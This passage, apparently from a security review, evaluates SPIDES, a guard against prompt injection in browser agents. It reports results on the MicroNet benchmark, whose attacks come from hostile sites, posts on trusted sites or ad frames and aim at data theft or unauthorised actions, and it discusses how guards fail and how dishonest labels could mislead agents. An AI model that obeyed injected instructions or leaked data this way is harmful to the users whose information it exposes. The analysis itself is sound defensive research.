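Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages. They put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list and labelled every element on them. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites. It also has 56 attacks. Half try to steal private data, and the other half try to make the agent take an unauthorised action. The attacker may run a whole site, post on a trusted one or control an embedded frame such as an advertisement.

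In 50 of the 56 attacks, once the attacker's instructions reach the agent's main model, the test program replaces the model's answer with the actions the attacker wants. A guard's results therefore don't improve if the model would have refused. The other six attacks plant false data instead of instructions. The program doesn't change the model's answers in those attacks, so the results depend on how convincing the data was.

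The researchers ran everything five times with each of five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. The ranges in the table run from the lowest model average to the highest.

| Measure | No guard | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeding | 57.5–95.7% | 53.2–73.2% | 4.6–6.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 58.2–91.1% | 58.2–93.2% | 42.9–67.5% | 67.1–86.1% |
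| Tasks completed with at most eight approvals, under equal guarantees | – | Fewer than SPIDES | Fewer than SPIDES | More than SOPGuard and UCM with every model |
| Approvals per completed task | None | 0.22 | None | 1.84 |
| Estimated cost per run | $0.17–$0.66 | Close to no guard | – | $0.37–$1.42 |

To compare the guards under equal guarantees, the researchers added approvals to SOPGuard and UCM wherever these would otherwise have allowed something that SPIDES prevents. SPIDES got more done at the same level of protection. It needed no approval in 21 of the 25 price comparisons, but over the whole benchmark it interrupted the user about eight times as often as the original SOPGuard, which the SPIDES paper criticises for asking too much.

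UCM's remaining failures all came from the six attacks with false data, which succeeded 43% to 63% of the time. Zverev and colleagues also built a variant, UCM+, whose quarantined model can return free text that stays hidden from the agent. UCM+ blocked all 56 attacks without requesting any approvals, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model. With Claude Opus 5, UCM+ completed 56.1% of tasks and SPIDES completed 69.3%. UCM+ does not track private data, so blocking these 56 attacks does not guarantee that it would block others.

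How much usefulness SPIDES costs depends on the model:

| Model | No guard | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 56.1% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 58.2% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 48.9% | 67.1% |

SPIDES reduced task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points with the first three models but raised it by 9 points with Claude Opus 5.5. The increase occurred because SPIDES hid the login details and phishing messages in some tasks from the main model, so Anthropic's safety filters blocked fewer of its responses. The drop of 5 to 11 points is probably a better estimate of how the guard itself affects task completion.

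Most of the cost comes from text the models read. SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of a run, although this estimate leaves out discounts for text the model has already processed. SPIDES made about one to three calls to the quarantined model per task, while UCM made 8 to 34 because its agent had to extract information one small answer at a time.

### How far the zero can be trusted

The simulated user never makes a mistake, so in the attack tests it refused any request that the attacker had influenced. In studies of other agents, real people approved between about a quarter and six-sevenths of harmful requests, depending on the wording and the setting. Zverev and colleagues do not report how many attacks led to a request. SPIDES stopped an attack without the user's help if the agent never revealed the attacker's text. But agents revealed one to three variables per task on average, so the 0%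 attack success rate must have depended partly on the user's refusals.

Approvals also take time: in Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the fullest and best-arranged version of a request took about 33 seconds to decide. At that rate, 1.84 approvals per task would take about a minute. Microsoft suggests that labels could improve the requests, since a guard with reader labels can show which data is about to reach whom. SPIDES could therefore distinguish the card number from the address, which SOPGuard's pop-up does not do.

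The comparison with SOPGuard needs care because the version tested may differ from the original. In the original, described by Wang and colleagues, the agent's own model infers which pages a piece of text came from. Zverev and colleagues describe their version as a policy check that adds no quarantined model, and do not state whether it keeps that inference. Their version seems to miss some transfers. It averaged 0.22 approvals per task, but 39% of the benchmark's tasks need data to cross between sites, so a guard that paused at least once in each of those would average at least about 0.39. Some of the transfers may also have used routes that SOPGuard does not check.

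Also, 39 of the 56 attacks fall outside SOPGuard's purpose, because they either take an unauthorised action or leak data within a single site. The high attack success rate against SOPGuard is therefore good evidence that an origin check covers too little. The paper gives no separate figure for leaks between sites, so the rate is weak evidence of how well SOPGuard stops them.

The same team designed SPIDES, wrote the benchmark and adapted the rival guards to it, so the tasks may unintentionally favour its approach. This is less of a concern because the code and data are public, and because Zverev also co-led the UCM paper and so had good reason to implement UCM properly. The zero follows from the design if the labels are right. The task completion rates are more open to doubt because they come from small artificial sites.

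SPIDES also works only with text outlines of pages. Some products in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's audit appeared to use screenshots, and a guard for such agents would need to hide the same content in the image. UCM already does this because it changes the page before the browser displays it.

### Who would label the web

On MicroNet every label is correct, because the researchers wrote them all. On the real web, site operators would have to add labels and keep them accurate as pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this to accessibility information, which many sites already provide. Missing accessibility labels inconvenience some users, but the consequences can be worse with SPIDES because it treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public. If an operator forgets to label a new comment box, every visiting agent loses protection from its contents. The opposite default would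 be safer but would require many more approvals on sites with few labels.

A model could supply missing labels, as in Prismata. Nikolić and colleagues tested a version that receives only a page's structure, with all text removed, so that injected instructions can't influence it. It missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, but about 7% on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. These miss rates are high, given what one wrong label did to UCM. No one has measured how SPIDES performs with labels like these, and it would be hard to decide from structure alone who may read a paragraph.

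Operators may also have reasons to label dishonestly. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) records a standards meeting in November 2025 at which a developer who works for a publisher said that such a company would want to "mark all content as untrusted and all ads as trusted". Another participant argued that labels still help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs to find only one sensitive item and can do so without hints. A third objected that a browser cannot tell honest labels from malicious ones, and later gave the example of a shop that marks its real price as unsafe and offers agents a higher one. SPIDES ignores labels from sites that are not on the user's list of trusted sites, but a respectable publisher that dislikes agents would probably be on that list.

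Labels are easier to obtain where a service already records who owns its data and who can see it. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label the results that GitHub's tools return to agents. Content from public repositories is labeled public and untrusted, and content from private ones is labeled private and trusted. Microsoft has added experimental checks based on such labels to GitHub's command-line coding agent and to its own toolkit for building agents. Because these agents call named tools, the guard can identify what each action does without having to interpret an ambiguous click.

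The nearest equivalent for browsers is in the draft WebMCP standard for tools supplied by web pages. Under Chrome's guidance (2026), developers should mark tools that return user-written content, tools that have serious consequences and tools that change nothing. The agent or browser can use these marks as hints when deciding whether to ask the user. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, unenforced trust labels made almost no difference to attacks. None of Chrome's three hints identifies who may read the data a tool returns, so a guard could not use them to check Permitted Flow.
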